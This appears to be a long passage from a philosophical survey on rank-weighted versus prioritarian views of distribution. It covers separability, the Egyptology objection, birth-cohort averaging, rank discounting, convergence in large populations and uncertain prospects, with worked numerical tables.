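Prioritarians can avoid choosing against Ann by applying g to her expected level, though the stranger's reasons would still differ in strength from Ann's own. They can also accept that helping someone matters more when she is badly off, even if nobody else exists. Parfit's comparison with altitude implies this, since the air is just as thin for someone who lives alone on a mountain. The single-person case is therefore a problem mainly for people who think priority is a way of settling conflicts between people. Rank weights fit that idea better, because a person on her own has all the weight and her interests count exactly as they do for her.

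Buchak's next charge, versions of which she credits to Broome and David McCarthy, is that we cannot tell from a ranking of distributions how much priority it gives to the worse off. Suppose we think it better for two people both to be moderately happy than for one to be very happy and the other unhappy. A prioritarian might value the moderately happy life at 256, the very happy one at 400 and the unhappy one at 100, and add their square roots. A utilitarian might value them at 16, 20 and 10, and add those numbers. Both get 32 for the equal outcome and 30 for the unequal one, and they will agree about every other distribution of these lives. Unless we have some independent way to measure how good the lives are, we can't say whether the ranking reflects priority or just smaller differences in well-being at the top. A utilitarian cannot reproduce the effect of rank weights by changing the numbers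 for lives, because under rank weighting the same two lives trade off differently when a third person's place in the order changes.

The third charge is that prioritarianism requires a meaningful zero for well-being. Buchak doubts whether such a point exists and whether we could find it, and she notes that we make most judgements about distribution without it. The charge doesn't apply to all prioritarian rules, because the Kolm-Pollak form needs a fixed unit but no zero. Still, prioritarians need a more informative measure of well-being than defenders of the generalized Gini do, as the earlier comparison with Sakamoto's results showed.

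Buchak has to explain why helping someone who is constantly hungry seems so much more important than helping someone who is comfortable, even when neither is compared with anyone else. She answers that we tend to picture both people getting the same object, such as a daily sandwich, which does the hungry person far more good. To isolate priority, we have to imagine equal benefits. For a person with enough to eat, a poorly paid job and a minor ailment, an equal benefit might mean curing the ailment and raising her pay dramatically. Buchak finds it hard to believe that this would matter less than the sandwiches. Those who still think it would matter less can combine rank weights with a concave g, which she calls hybrid prioritarianism, but they then take on the problems of both views.

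### Ann, Bob and Cecil

Buchak accepts that her view violates separability and illustrates this with three people. Option 1 puts Ann at 125 and Bob at 200, and option 2 puts Ann at 100 and Bob at 300. Cecil is equally well off either way. With weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, which option is better depends on Cecil's level.

| Cecil's level | Option 1, before dividing by 9 | Option 2, before dividing by 9 | Better |
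|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 5×125 + 3×150 + 200 = 1,275 | 5×100 + 3×150 + 300 = 1,250 | Option 1 |
| 0 | 5×0 + 3×125 + 200 = 575 | 5×0 + 3×100 + 300 = 600 | Option 2 |

Option 1 gives Ann 25 units more than option 2 and Bob 100 fewer, so it is better only if Ann's units count more than four times as much as Bob's. Ann's units count five times as much when Cecil's level is between theirs and three times as much when it is below both. Option 1 is better only if Cecil's level is between 112.5 and 212.5. If it is above 300, Ann's weight is 5 and Bob's is 3, and option 2 is better by 175.

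Buchak illustrates the difficulty by adapting Parfit's divided world. Ann and Bob don't know that Cecil exists, and he doesn't know about them. It is hard to see how his level could affect which option is better.

Buchak replies that overall good is always the good of some set of people. For the set containing only Ann and Bob, Cecil's level is irrelevant. The importance function used for three people, I(p) = p², gives the worse off of two people a weight of 3/4 and the better off a weight of 1/4. Option 1 then scores 143.75 and option 2 scores 150, so option 2 is better for Ann and Bob whatever Cecil's level. For the set containing all three, Cecil's level does matter, but Buchak sees nothing strange in this because Cecil belongs to that set.

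So if Cecil is at 150, option 2 is better for Ann and Bob as a group, and option 1 is better for Ann, Bob and Cecil as a group. These claims don't contradict each other. Similarly, one chain can be stronger than another, but the two may be equally strong once we add the same link to both. But Ann and Bob's government has to choose one option, and Buchak agrees that it must first decide whose good to promote.

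### Choosing the set

Buchak compares this to conflicts that everyone faces, where what is good for one's family may be bad for one's country, or what is good for one's country may be bad for humanity. In those conflicts, however, somebody outside the smaller group usually loses. Cecil loses nothing if the government chooses option 2, and Ann and Bob's interests have already been taken into account. Buchak acknowledges this difference but says that what is good for the two groups still conflicts, because Ann and Bob occupy different positions in each. A critic of rank weights would reply that a group can't have an interest that none of its members has, and that the only member with an interest in option 1 is Ann, whose interest was already included.

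The set could include only the people affected. Buchak mentions this possibility and says it amounts to a known view about competing claims. This restriction prevents Cecil and the Egyptians from influencing choices that don't affect them, but it causes problems when we compare more than two options. For example, suppose Cecil stays at 150 in options 1 and 2, and a third option puts all three people at 140.

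| Comparison | People affected | Scores | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 and option 3 | All three | 1,275 and 1,260 | Option 1 |
| Option 3 and option 2 | All three | 1,260 and 1,250 | Option 3 |
| Option 2 and option 1 | Ann and Bob | 150 and 143.75 | Option 2 |

The scores for all three people are again given before dividing by 9. Option 1 is better than option 3, which is better than option 2, which is better than option 1. The government can't choose a best option, because each is worse than another.

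We could break the circle by counting everyone affected by any option on the menu. All three people would then count in every comparison, and option 1 would be best. But if option 3 became unavailable, Cecil would no longer count and option 2 would be best. The government would change its choice because it had lost an option it was never going to take. Some philosophers accept this dependence on the menu, but Buchak sets such views aside, and they fit poorly with a single ranking of outcomes by overall good.

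A set that stays the same across choices avoids both problems, but it also lets unaffected people count again, since anyone in the set can change the ranking. The Egyptians count if the set contains everyone who ever lives. If it contains only a present society, they don't, but villagers unaffected by a policy still do. Buchak leaves open who belongs in the set, listing as possibilities the people at stake in a particular choice, our present society, present and future people everywhere, and humanity as a whole.

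Buchak's reply therefore turns the Egyptology objection into one about whom to include in the set. This is some progress, because it shows that rank weights are consistent and that the Egyptians need not count. But we still need a reason to leave them out, beyond wanting to avoid the objection. Her analogy suggests one. Links belong to a chain because they hold the same load together, and a loose link in a drawer has no effect on the chain's strength. If people form a society in a similar way, it makes sense to ask how good things are for that society and to weight its members accordingly. This would make Buchak's view relational in scope, and it would inherit the problem of secession. It would also leave open how to treat outsiders whom a policy affects, which matters to anyone who has to fix the set in advance, such as a legislature or the designer of an AI system.

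### Tests of people's judgements

Both sides appeal to intuitions, so it would be useful to know how widely people share them. Economists have used questionnaires and experiments to test some of the principles involved, but few of these tests concern separability itself.

Amiel and Cowell (1992), in *Measurement of Income Inequality*, asked students to compare the inequality of income distributions, using numerical and verbal questions. Barbara Jancewicz puts their number at 1,108, from the United States, Britain, Israel and Germany. Neither the transfer principle, which is Pigou-Dalton applied to income, nor decomposability had universal support. Decomposability is the principle that if two populations have the same size and average income, and one is more unequal, it should still be more unequal after each merges with an identical third group.

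The third group plays a similar role to Rick. If someone thinks that the more equal of two distributions with the same total is always better, rejecting decomposability means rejecting existence independence. But the students judged inequality in incomes, and they may have had other views about which distribution was better. Some of their answers were also puzzling. For *Measurement of income inequality re-examined*, Jancewicz repeated the questionnaire with 132 sociology and economics students in Poland and interviewed some of them. She found several problems that had led respondents to answer inconsistently, so we shouldn't assume that every departure from an axiom reflects a considered objection to it.

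Health economists have come closer to comparing the two families of rules. They often measure health in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health, and usually add up everyone's QALYs. In 2004 Bleichrodt, John Quiggin and a third coauthor proposed weighting each person's QALYs by rank, which applies the generalized Gini to health. *A nonparametric elicitation of the equity-efficiency trade-off in cost-utility analysis* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and Stolk, 2005) then estimated the weights. It also allowed each person's QALYs to be transformed by a curve like the prioritarian g, to separate priority based on level from priority based on rank.

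The researchers recruited 69 students in Rotterdam and 208 members of the Dutch public, and analysed answers from 65 of the students and 179 of the public. Participants took the role of a health policy maker choosing between two equally expensive treatments for a group of newborns with an unnamed disease. Each treatment gave one part of the group more QALYs than the other. They chose newborns so that participants would not see themselves as possible patients and let their own attitude to risk affect their answers.

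The first stage measured the curve. The better-off half started at 10 QALYs and the worse-off half at 8. Respondents said how many QALYs the better-off half would need for a second treatment, which left the worse-off half with 5, to be equally good. The computer repeated the question from each new answer until it had six steps, each worth the same loss of three QALYs to the worse-off half. The steps were roughly equal, at about five QALYs each, so the curve was close to a straight line from about 10 to 40 QALYs, with a slight bend in the student sample.

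In the second stage, the better-off group ranged from a sixth to five-sixths of the newborns. When the groups were equal in size, participants gave the better-off half about 0.4 of the weight and the worse-off half about 0.6. Many participants also seemed to overestimate the size of small groups and underestimate the size of large ones. After correcting for this, Bleichrodt and colleagues put the better-off half's weight at 0.375, so a QALY counted about 1.7 times as much in the worse-off half.

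The experiment did not vary the health of unaffected people, but its two stages together bear on separability. Suppose the better-off half drops from 40 QALYs to 30, and the worse-off half starts at 10. If g is straight over this range, a prioritarian sum requires the worse-off half to rise to 20 to make up for the loss. With a weight of 0.4 for the better-off half, a rise to about 16.7 is enough. No single g fits both the straight line in the first stage and this preference for the worse-off half in the second. Separability, together with Pareto, anonymity and continuity, requires a sum of g(w), so the typical answers violate at least one of those conditions.

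That is evidence that rank weights describe people's preferences, but it is fragile. Individuals differed widely, which the medians don't show. Among the public, about 21% had a curve that gave priority to lower levels, 18% had a straight line, 17% had a curve in the opposite direction, and the rest fitted no category. The correction for group size may also have removed some real concern about distribution, as Bleichrodt and colleagues admit. Experiments on the quality of other people's lives have found that both level and rank contribute to priority.

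Turpcu, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2012), in *How to aggregate health?*, tested separability directly in two experiments with 345 students. Participants chose between two treatments that distributed health differently among patients. The questions differed only in the health of patients whom the choice did not affect. In one version, participants had to work out which results the treatments had in common. In the other, they were told these results, in words in one experiment and in numbers in the other.

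| | Students | Violations, common results implied | Violations, common results stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 162 | 44% | 28% |
| Experiment 2 | 183 | 31% | 8% |

If a violation means switching from one treatment to the other between two questions, someone who chose at random would commit a violation half the time. The 44% rate is close to that, so confusion could explain much of it. At the other extreme, a 4% chance of a slip on each question would be enough to cause violations 8% of the time. When people could easily see that some patients would fare the same either way, most did not let those patients affect their choice, even though the patients were part of the same decision problem and not remote from it, as the ancient Egyptians are.

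But stating the common results may have both cleared up confusion and suggested to participants that they were meant to cancel those results out. A defender of rank weights could also say that it drew attention away from how the affected patients compared with everyone else. Turpcu and colleagues do not treat either version as the correct one, and they doubt that anyone can find a single canonical way to present such choices.

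## Attempts to limit the influence of remote people

Someone may want unaffected neighbours to count without wanting the ancient Egyptians to count. Relational egalitarians distinguish the two by asking who shares institutions with whom, which takes more information than a list of well-being levels. Other writers have looked for rules that need less information. One such rule groups people by date of birth, and others make each person's weight shrink quickly with her rank. Another argument is that the world contains so many unaffected people that non-separable rules behave almost like separable ones.

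### Averaging within birth cohorts

Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, divides time into periods of perhaps a year and takes the average lifetime well-being of the people born in each. If aₜ is the average for period t, the value of a population is

a₁ + a₂ + … + a_T

Average utilitarianism averages over everyone who ever lives, so in the earlier example, nine past lives at 70 made it bad to add a tenth at 60. If the nine lived in ancient Egypt and the tenth person is the only one born this year, Grill's sum rises by 60 however well the Egyptians lived. A longer future is better on this view because each further period adds to the sum, but doubling the number of people born each year at the same levels doesn't change the sum.

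Grill assigns people to their period of birth because the obvious alternative, counting a life in every year it lasts, can reward early death. Suppose one person lives for 80 years and has a lifetime level of 90. Another could live for the same 80 years at a lifetime level of 50, or die at 70 with a level of 48. If the second person lives to 80, the average is 70 in every year, and the yearly averages sum to 5,600. If the second person dies at 70, the average is 69 for 70 years and 90 for the last ten, and the sum rises to 5,730. If each life counts only once, the early death lowers the score.

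Grill admits that a more general objection survives, because the value of adding a life still depends on how well its contemporaries live. He finds it implausible that his own life has less value the happier his brother is. He is more comfortable with this dependence for future people. If we set up a fund for somebody who will be born in 2207, and then learn that twice as many people will be born that year as we thought, he is willing to say the benefit is worth half as much.

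Tarsney and colleagues wrote their cases of the ancient Mesoamerican and the fish as replies to Grill, whose rule removes the Egyptians from our decisions but not from the Mesoamerican's. If other species count, prospective parents might also have a reason to avoid a year in which huge numbers of cicadas hatch, so that their child belongs to a smaller cohort and does more to raise its average. Special relativity raises another problem, because observers moving at different speeds can disagree about whether two distant births fall in the same year. The rule must then either make a population's value depend on the observer's speed or treat one observer's calendar as correct.

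Grouping people by their relationships instead of their birth dates would not help, because relationships don't sort people into separate groups. You may have a morally important relationship with your grandmother, and she with hers, and so on back to the time of ancient Egypt, without having one with anyone who lived then.

In the most damaging objection, Tarsney and colleagues compare two outcomes in which the same three people exist. The outcomes differ in when person j is born and in everyone's well-being.

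| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Person i | 11, born in period 2 | 10, born in period 2 |
| Person j | 21, born in period 1 | 20, born in period 2 |
| Person k | 31, born in period 1 | 30, born in period 1 |
| Average for period 1 | 26 | 30 |
| Average for period 2 | 11 | 15 |
| Sum of averages | 37 | 45 |

Everyone is worse off in B, yet B has the higher score. Person j is below the average of the first cohort and above the average of the second, so the delay raises both averages. The delay alone would raise their sum from 37 to 47. Taking one unit of well-being from each person then lowers each average by one, so the sum is 45. The delay would still raise the score if everyone lost 4.9 units.

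One might reply that nobody could have been born in a different period, so j is two different people. The rule would then favour having the worse-off child at a cost to everybody else, which is hardly better.

The same problem affects any rule that adds up averages for separate groups, if people can belong to different groups in different outcomes. A sum of national averages would sometimes favour migration that left everyone worse off. Rank weights within each group don't help. If we score each cohort by the ordinary Gini, with weights of 3/4 and 1/4 for two people, outcome A gets 23.5 + 11 = 34.5 and outcome B gets 30 + 12.5 = 42.5. Grill's grouping therefore violates the Pareto principle, which both average and total utilitarianism satisfy when the same people exist. It also still lets remote contemporaries count.

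### Leaving out the past

A blunter approach applies the rule only to people in our causal future, those our actions could in principle still affect. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) object in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that this abandons the aim of making the world as a whole better. They also show that it can bring people with the same values and information into conflict.

Suppose each of two agents wants the highest average welfare among people who live from that agent's own time onwards. The first agent chooses between creating one person at 0, who will die before the second agent acts, and creating one person at −1, who will live later. The second agent then chooses between creating three people at 5 and creating one person at 6.

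If the first agent creates the person at 0, the second ignores that person and creates the one at 6, because 6 is a higher average than 5. The first agent, who counts both lives, gets an average of 3. If the first agent creates the person at −1, the second has to include that person and does better by creating the three people at 5, which gives an average of 3.5 rather than 2.5. The first agent therefore chooses the life at −1. Both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which gives an average of 3.75 for the first agent and 5 for the second. A firm agreement could prevent this, but the agents would not need one under a separable rule, because the second would rank the final options the same way whoever had lived before.

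### Discounting by rank

Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, keep everyone in the calculation and reduce the weights geometrically. They order people from worst off to best off and score a population by

β[g(w₍₁₎) − g(c)] + β²[g(w₍₂₎) − g(c)] + … + βⁿ[g(w₍ₙ₎) − g(c)],

where β is between 0 and 1, g is continuous and increasing, and c is a fixed number that is zero or higher. Without the β terms, this is critical-level generalized utilitarianism. With them, a person's weight depends on how many people are worse off than she is.

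We saw that with geometric weights and a fixed population, an unaffected person can reverse a ranking only if their welfare is between that of the people affected. Asheim and Zuber use two axioms to extend this to whether the unaffected person exists at all. Under the first, leaving out an unaffected person who is worse off than everyone else never changes the ranking, even if the outcomes contain different numbers of people. Under the second, leaving out an unaffected person who is better off than everyone else doesn't change the ranking if the two outcomes contain equally many people.

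That proviso matters for Parfit's original case, the decision to have a child. Take β = ½, a straight line for g and a c of zero, and suppose the only other person who ever lives is an Egyptian at 100. Without the child, the score is 50. If the child would be at level z, below 100, the child takes the first position and the Egyptian moves to the second, so the score becomes z/2 + 25. This is an improvement only if z is above 50. With two Egyptians at 100, z must be above 75, and with ten it must be above 99.9. Egyptians who were worse off than the child would make no difference. Learning that some ancient Egyptians were very well off could therefore still give us a reason not to have children.

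Asheim and Zuber designed the rule to solve a different problem, the Repugnant Conclusion. The rule avoids it because the weights shrink so quickly that any number of people at the same level can add only a limited amount to the score. In the example with β = ½, ten people at 100 score 99.9, and no number of people at 1 can score more than 1. The rule also avoids what Arrhenius calls the Very Sadistic Conclusion, that for any population of terrible lives there is a worse population in which everyone has a life worth living.

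Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Additively-separable and rank-discounted variable-population social welfare functions*, show that the rule gives up separability for a fixed population in exchange. Asheim and Zuber derive the rule from seven axioms. The seventh says that if one population is better than another, there is some level such that populations with everyone at that level, including arbitrarily large ones, rank between the two. Spears and Stefánsson keep the other six axioms, replace the seventh with separability for a fixed population, and get critical-level generalized utilitarianism. So someone who accepts the six shared axioms has to choose between limiting the importance of numbers in this way and ignoring the levels of unaffected people.

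They also point out that the limit applies to bad lives. With β = ½, a single person at −2 scores −1, while a million people at −0.9 score about −0.9. The rule therefore ranks the outcome with a million people as better, and would still do so if there were a billion. This seems a serious drawback of avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion in this way.

Pivato (2018), in *Rank-additive population axiology*, studies a wider family of rules, in which each position in the well-being ranking has its own increasing function of well-being and a population's score is the sum of these functions' values. The family includes prioritarian sums and Asheim and Zuber's rule. Pivato distinguishes versions that rank only the people who exist from versions that also include everyone who might have existed but doesn't, at a well-being level of zero. In the second kind, good lives are ranked from the best down and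 bad lives from the worst up.

These versions satisfy what Pivato calls existence independence of the wretched. If two outcomes contain the same number of good lives and the same number of bad ones, adding an unaffected person who is closer to zero than anyone else cannot change their ranking. Adding a life worth living is also always an improvement. But if the weights shrink fast enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, the best-off people get the largest weights. With weights of ½ and ¼, people at 100 and 50 score 62.5, while two people at 75 score 56.25. Pivato regards the failure of full existence independence as a major problem for rank-additive rules, although the prioritarian sums in the family do satisfy it.

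We saw that geometric weights can come close to leximin in a large population. Asheim and Zuber prove that if we copy two populations enough times, their rule ranks the copies as a version of leximin does, whatever the value of β. Tarsney and Thomas give an example with unaffected people instead of copies. One option adds two people at 99, and the other adds one at 98 and one at 1,000. If nobody else exists and β = ½, the second option is better, by 299 to 74.25. If there are also ten unaffected people at 100, the first option is better. This kind of discounting therefore lets remote people push a moderate rule towards leximin, rather than limiting their influence.

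A natural alternative is to let weights depend on the share of the population below someone instead of the number, as the ordinary Gini does. Copying everyone then leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. Asheim and Zuber, in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, argue that rules with this property must let either a single worst-off person or a large enough number of better-off people override everyone else. For anyone who accepts the second option, share-based weights work much better in a large world.

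### When the background is large

Tarsney and Thomas divide the people in a choice into a foreground, which differs between the options, and a background, which is the same in all of them. They say that a non-additive rule converges with an additive one if, whenever the additive rule ranks one foreground above another, the non-additive rule does too, given a large enough background. Some feature of the background, such as its average welfare or its whole distribution of welfare, must stay fixed as it grows. The size required depends on the foregrounds, and when the additive rule ranks them equally, convergence does not determine how the non-additive rule ranks them.

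The result for average utilitarianism is easy to derive. If the background has an average of c, adding a group to it changes the overall average by

(the group's total − c × the group's size) / (the group's size + the background's size).

The numerator is the group's score under critical-level utilitarianism, with c as the critical level. The denominator is almost the same for any two groups that are small compared with the background, so the numerator determines their ranking.

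In McMahan's example, with everyone else at 1, the group of 100,000 people at 5 has a critical-level score of 400,000, and the group of 1,000 people at 50 has a score of 49,000. Under average utilitarianism, adding the larger group is also better once the background population exceeds 12,820. McMahan starts with a background population of 10,000 and reverses the verdict by finding another 2,821 people, which matches this threshold.

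Other rules converge with additive ones too, though not always with one that has much in common with the original.

| Rule | Rule it converges with | What the background determines |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | Critical-level utilitarianism | The critical level |
| Average prioritarianism | Prioritarian sum with the same g | The critical level |
| Total well-being minus a penalty for the average gap | Prioritarian sum | The shape of g and the critical level |
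| Weights that fall with absolute rank to a floor above zero | Total utilitarianism | Neither |
| Weights that fall geometrically towards zero | Critical-level leximin, which is separable but not a sum of g(w) | The critical level |

The result for weights with a floor holds if nobody in the foreground is worse off than the worst-off person in the background. Once enough background people are worse off than everyone affected, the affected people's weights are all close to the floor, and the priority for the worse off disappears. The geometric result requires background people above, below and between all the levels in the foreground.

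The result for the third rule comes from a general theorem about egalitarian rules that subtract a measure of inequality from total or average well-being. The measure must depend only on the share of people at each level of well-being and change smoothly with those shares. If the original rule satisfies Pareto, the curve in the additive rule never slopes downwards. If Pigou-Dalton transfers never make things worse under the original rule, the curve never bends upwards.

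Convergence can bring back problems that a rule seemed to avoid. Average utilitarianism never ranks a huge population at welfare level 1 above a smaller one at 100 when each is considered alone. But with a large background population at 0, it ranks adding enough people at 1 above adding the smaller group at 100. With a large background population at 50, it ranks adding enough people at 10 below adding a group at −100. An additive rule implies one of the corresponding conclusions about whole populations, depending on its critical level, while average utilitarianism implies both conclusions about additions because its critical level depends on the background.

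### How rank weights become a curve

Tarsney and Thomas note that their general theorem covers the most obvious way of applying share-based rank weights to populations of different sizes.

Let F(x) be the share of the population at or below level x, and let k(t) be the weight of someone who has a share t of the population below her. For the ordinary Gini, k(t) = 2(1 − t). Suppose the population is very large and only a few people's levels change. Their moves hardly alter F, so we can treat it as fixed. If one of them rises from level a to level b, we can divide the rise into tiny steps. At each level x on the way, a share F(x) of the population is below her, so the step counts k(F(x)) times its size. Adding up the steps gives the area under k(F(x)) between a and b. This is g(b) − g(a), where

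g(w) = ∫₀ʷ k(F(x)) dx.

Each affected person therefore contributes g(w), and the rule ranks outcomes by the sum of these contributions. The curve g rises because the weights are positive. It is concave because a person at a higher level has a larger share of people below them and so gets a smaller weight, although it is straight across any range of levels with no background people. If a choice changes how many people exist, we also subtract a constant for each person, which sets the critical level.

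We can check this with the penalty rule in the table. The rule scores a population by its total well-being minus α times its size times the average gap in well-being between two people. The slope of its limiting curve is 1 + 2α − 4αF(w). As α approaches ½, the slope approaches 2(1 − F(w)), the weight under the ordinary Gini.

If we choose y over x, Able rises from 50 to 54 and Baker falls from 100 to 90. Suppose a million other people are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Moving Rick from 10 to 70 puts one more person above Able, which raises Able's weight by about two parts in a million and leaves Baker's unchanged. This could change the ranking of x and y only if they were almost tied. So in practice we no longer need to consider Rick, and we can compare x and y by adding g(w) for Able and Baker alone.

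But the comparison still depends on how well the million live.

| Background levels, spread evenly | g(w) under the ordinary Gini | Able's gain in y | Baker's loss in y | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 2w − w²/100 | 3.84 | 1.00 | y |
| 0 to 1,000 | 2w − w²/1,000 | 7.58 | 18.10 | x |

In the first case, half the background population is better off than Able and almost nobody is better off than Baker, so Able has far more weight. In the second, most of the background population is better off than both of them, and their weights are nearly equal. Both versions of the rule are additive for small choices, but their curves differ and they give opposite verdicts.

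### How many people are in the background

Whether this applies in practice depends on the number of unaffected people, which Tarsney and Thomas argue is very large. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, more than ten times the number alive today. If other animals count, the figure is much higher. Assuming that there are 10¹¹ wild mammals at any time and that a tenth of them die each year, they estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰.

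Some people think simpler animals should count for less. If we count each mammal in proportion to its lifespan and the number of neurons in its cortex, with mice as the typical case, the equivalent number falls to about 10¹³, still a thousand times the present human population. There may also be life elsewhere in the universe, which appears to be at least 100 times larger than the part we could ever reach. If life is common, nearly all of it is permanently beyond our influence. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident about this.

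These numbers are large compared with the effects of most policies, but not compared with everything we might affect. If humanity keeps its present size until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, there could be 10¹⁷ future people. Tarsney and Thomas ask how much average well-being the present generation should give up to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent those lives. They assume an even chance of catastrophe and an average well-being of 1 for the present generation, 2 for the future people and 0 for the background population. A small reduction in the risk is then worth a loss in the present generation's average well-being equal to that reduction multiplied by the figure below.

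| Rule | Size of the background | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | 0 | 2 |
| Average utilitarianism | 10¹³ | About 4,000 |
| Average utilitarianism | 10²⁰ | About 20 million |
| Critical-level utilitarianism, with a critical level of 0 | Any | 20 million |

Cutting the risk by one in 100 million would therefore be worth a loss of 0.2 per person with the largest background, but only 0.00004 with a background of 10¹³. A background of that size makes average utilitarianism practically additive for a decision about clinics, but not for one about humanity's survival.

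We know even less about how well the background population lives. If it consists mainly of small animals that die young, its average welfare may be close to zero or slightly below. Tarsney and Thomas add that if it consists mainly of advanced alien civilizations, the average could be almost anything. This uncertainty matters because the distribution of welfare in the background population determines g.

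### Whether convergence answers the objection

Convergence weakens one version of the Egyptology objection. Under share-based weights, a single remote person can reverse a ranking only if the options are almost tied, so checking how one particular Egyptian lived would be pointless. A government could choose a curve that reflected its best estimate of F and then leave unaffected people out of its everyday decisions, in which case its policies might look exactly like a prioritarian's.

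However, Parfit's example concerned the quality of life of the ancient Egyptians as a whole, and a whole population can still change the curve. A critic can therefore restate the objection by changing "some remote person" to "enough remote people" in the premise. It seems no more plausible that the lives of a million strangers should settle the trade between Able and Baker than that Rick's life should.

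Under average utilitarianism, counting 10²⁰ vertebrates would leave the Egyptians with little influence. The animals would largely determine the critical level, so we would need to study fish instead of Egyptians. But under the ordinary Gini, the animals do not affect the comparison if nearly all of them are worse off than the people affected. Past humans then matter again, and an excavation could still determine whether to tax Baker for Able's benefit.

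A large background can even give remote people control over what we do. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in our galaxy is an average utilitarian and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy is a total utilitarian. The Andromedans create enormously many short-lived animals with well-being close to zero and send us proof. Our critical level is now close to zero, so we act as total utilitarians would. If we followed the ordinary Gini instead, the Andromedans could create people at levels that made g steeper or flatter wherever it suited them. Tarsney and Thomas don't think this counts heavily against non-additive rules, since almost any agent can be exploited in some way. But it is a clear example of our choices depending on remote people, as in the Egyptology objection, and it arises because the background is large.

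A defender of rank weights can reply that prioritarians need a curve too, and have to choose it by judgement. Deriving it from the actual distribution of well-being at least gives a reason for one shape over another. That is an advantage for someone who already believes that priority depends on relative position, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks that how much a benefit to a person at 50 matters is determined by what life at 50 is like. On that view, g would have been the same even if the Egyptians had all lived at 1,000.

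The defender could remove the dependence by fixing F and never updating it on new evidence, as the designer of an AI objective might. The rule would then be fully separable, because g could not change. But the weights would no longer reflect how people actually rank against one another, which was the reason for using rank weights.

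## Separability when outcomes are uncertain

So far we have compared known outcomes, each described by a list of levels. Usually we don't know which outcome an option will lead to, and a ranking of known outcomes does not settle how to rank uncertain options. Some ways of extending the ranking to uncertain options again let unaffected people change how the options rank, even if the rule for known outcomes is a prioritarian sum.

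### Prospects

Decision theorists describe an uncertain option as a prospect, which lists the possible states of the world, the probability of each, and the option's outcome in each. Someone is sure to be unaffected by a choice between two prospects if, in every state, she is equally well off under both. Her well-being can still differ from one state to another. Under Prospect Separability, which Adler states formally, the ranking of two prospects does not depend on the well-being, in any state, of people who are sure to be unaffected.

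A known outcome is a prospect with the same outcome in every state. A rule that is not separable for known outcomes, such as the generalized Gini, therefore cannot satisfy Prospect Separability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a practical argument for separability. If Prospect Separability holds, a decision-maker can ignore the dead and the inhabitants of distant planets without estimating how well off they are in each state. This is convenient, though a rough estimate might be enough.

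Some prioritarians, including Nils Holtug, judge choices only by the outcomes they actually lead to. On this view, the ranking of known outcomes is enough to say which choice was better. But someone who has to choose before knowing the outcome still needs a procedure for choosing, and the question of separability under uncertainty arises again for that procedure.

### Three extensions of a prioritarian sum

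There are three well-known ways to extend prioritarianism to prospects:

- Ex post prioritarianism adds up g(w) in each state, then averages the sums over the states, weighted by probability.
- Ex ante prioritarianism finds each person's expected well-being first, then applies g to it and adds up the results.
- The third rule finds the equally distributed equivalent in each state, which is the level that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. It then averages these levels over the states.

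An egalitarian could use the third rule, which appeared earlier, to prefer prospect G to prospect H in Broome's coin case. All three rules rank known outcomes the same way, but they differ in the order in which they average and apply g. This order also matters for learning systems trained on expected returns.

Suppose Ann can have a level of 4.41 for certain or take a gamble that leaves her at 1 or 9 with equal chances. Cecil's level is certain and is the same whichever she chooses. Let g be the square root function.

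| Rule | Cecil at 4: sure option | Cecil at 4: gamble | Cecil at 16: sure option | Cecil at 16: gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post | 4.10 | 4.00 | 6.10 | 6.00 |
| Ex ante | 4.10 | 4.24 | 6.10 | 6.24 |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent | 4.2025 | 4.25 | 9.3025 | 9.25 |

The ex post rule ranks the sure option higher whatever Cecil's level, and the ex ante rule ranks the gamble higher. The third rule ranks the gamble higher if Cecil is at 4 and the sure option higher if he is at 16.

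The third rule averages the two people's square roots in each state and squares the result to get the equally distributed equivalent. With Cecil at 4, the sure option has an average root of (2.1 + 2)/2 = 2.05, so its score is 4.2025. The gamble has an average root of 1.5 or 2.5, so its equally distributed equivalent is 2.25 or 6.25, and its score is the average of these, 4.25.

Cecil's level affects which option scores higher. If c is the square root of his level, four times the score is 4.41 + 4.2c + c² for the sure option and 5 + 4c + c² for the gamble. The c² terms cancel. Ann's expected level is 0.59 higher under the gamble, but 2c times the expected square root of her level is 0.2c higher under the sure option. The options tie when c is 2.95, which corresponds to a level of about 8.7 for Cecil. Above that level, the sure option scores higher.

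With more unaffected people, c is the sum of the square roots of their levels. Two people at 4 have the same effect as one at 16, so the sure option is better. Under this rule, Ann's choice can depend on how many Egyptians there were as well as on how well they lived. With a large population at known positive levels, c is so large that the rule ranks Ann's options as the ex post rule does. The two rules can disagree if the unaffected people's levels vary between states, because Ann's gains then count for more in states where the others are better off.

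The proof that separability leads to a sum included a function H, which we could drop because it changed the scores of outcomes but not their order. Under uncertainty, H matters because we average the scores. The third rule squares the average root before averaging over states, so its H is curved and the contributions of unaffected people no longer cancel. They cancel in every case only if H is a straight line. An exponential H makes them cancel when the unaffected people's levels are certain, but Prospect Separability also covers levels that vary between states.

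### What each extension gives up

The ex post and ex ante rules both satisfy Prospect Separability, but someone might still want the third rule because of cases in which people share the same fate. Suppose that a sure option puts Ann and Cecil both at 4.41, while a gamble puts both at 1 or both at 9, with equal chances. There is no inequality in any state, and each person's expected level is higher under the gamble, at 5. The ex post rule ranks the sure option higher, because the average of the square roots of 1 and 9 is 2, which is less than 2.1, the square root of 4.41. The third rule ranks the gamble higher, because when everyone has the same level, that level is the equally distributed equivalent.

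The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses another pair of prospects to show a conflict that no extension of prioritarianism avoids. In one, there is an equal chance that Carlie is at 80 and Dave at 20, or the reverse. In the other, both are certain to be at the same level, slightly below 50. If g is the square root, that level can be 46.

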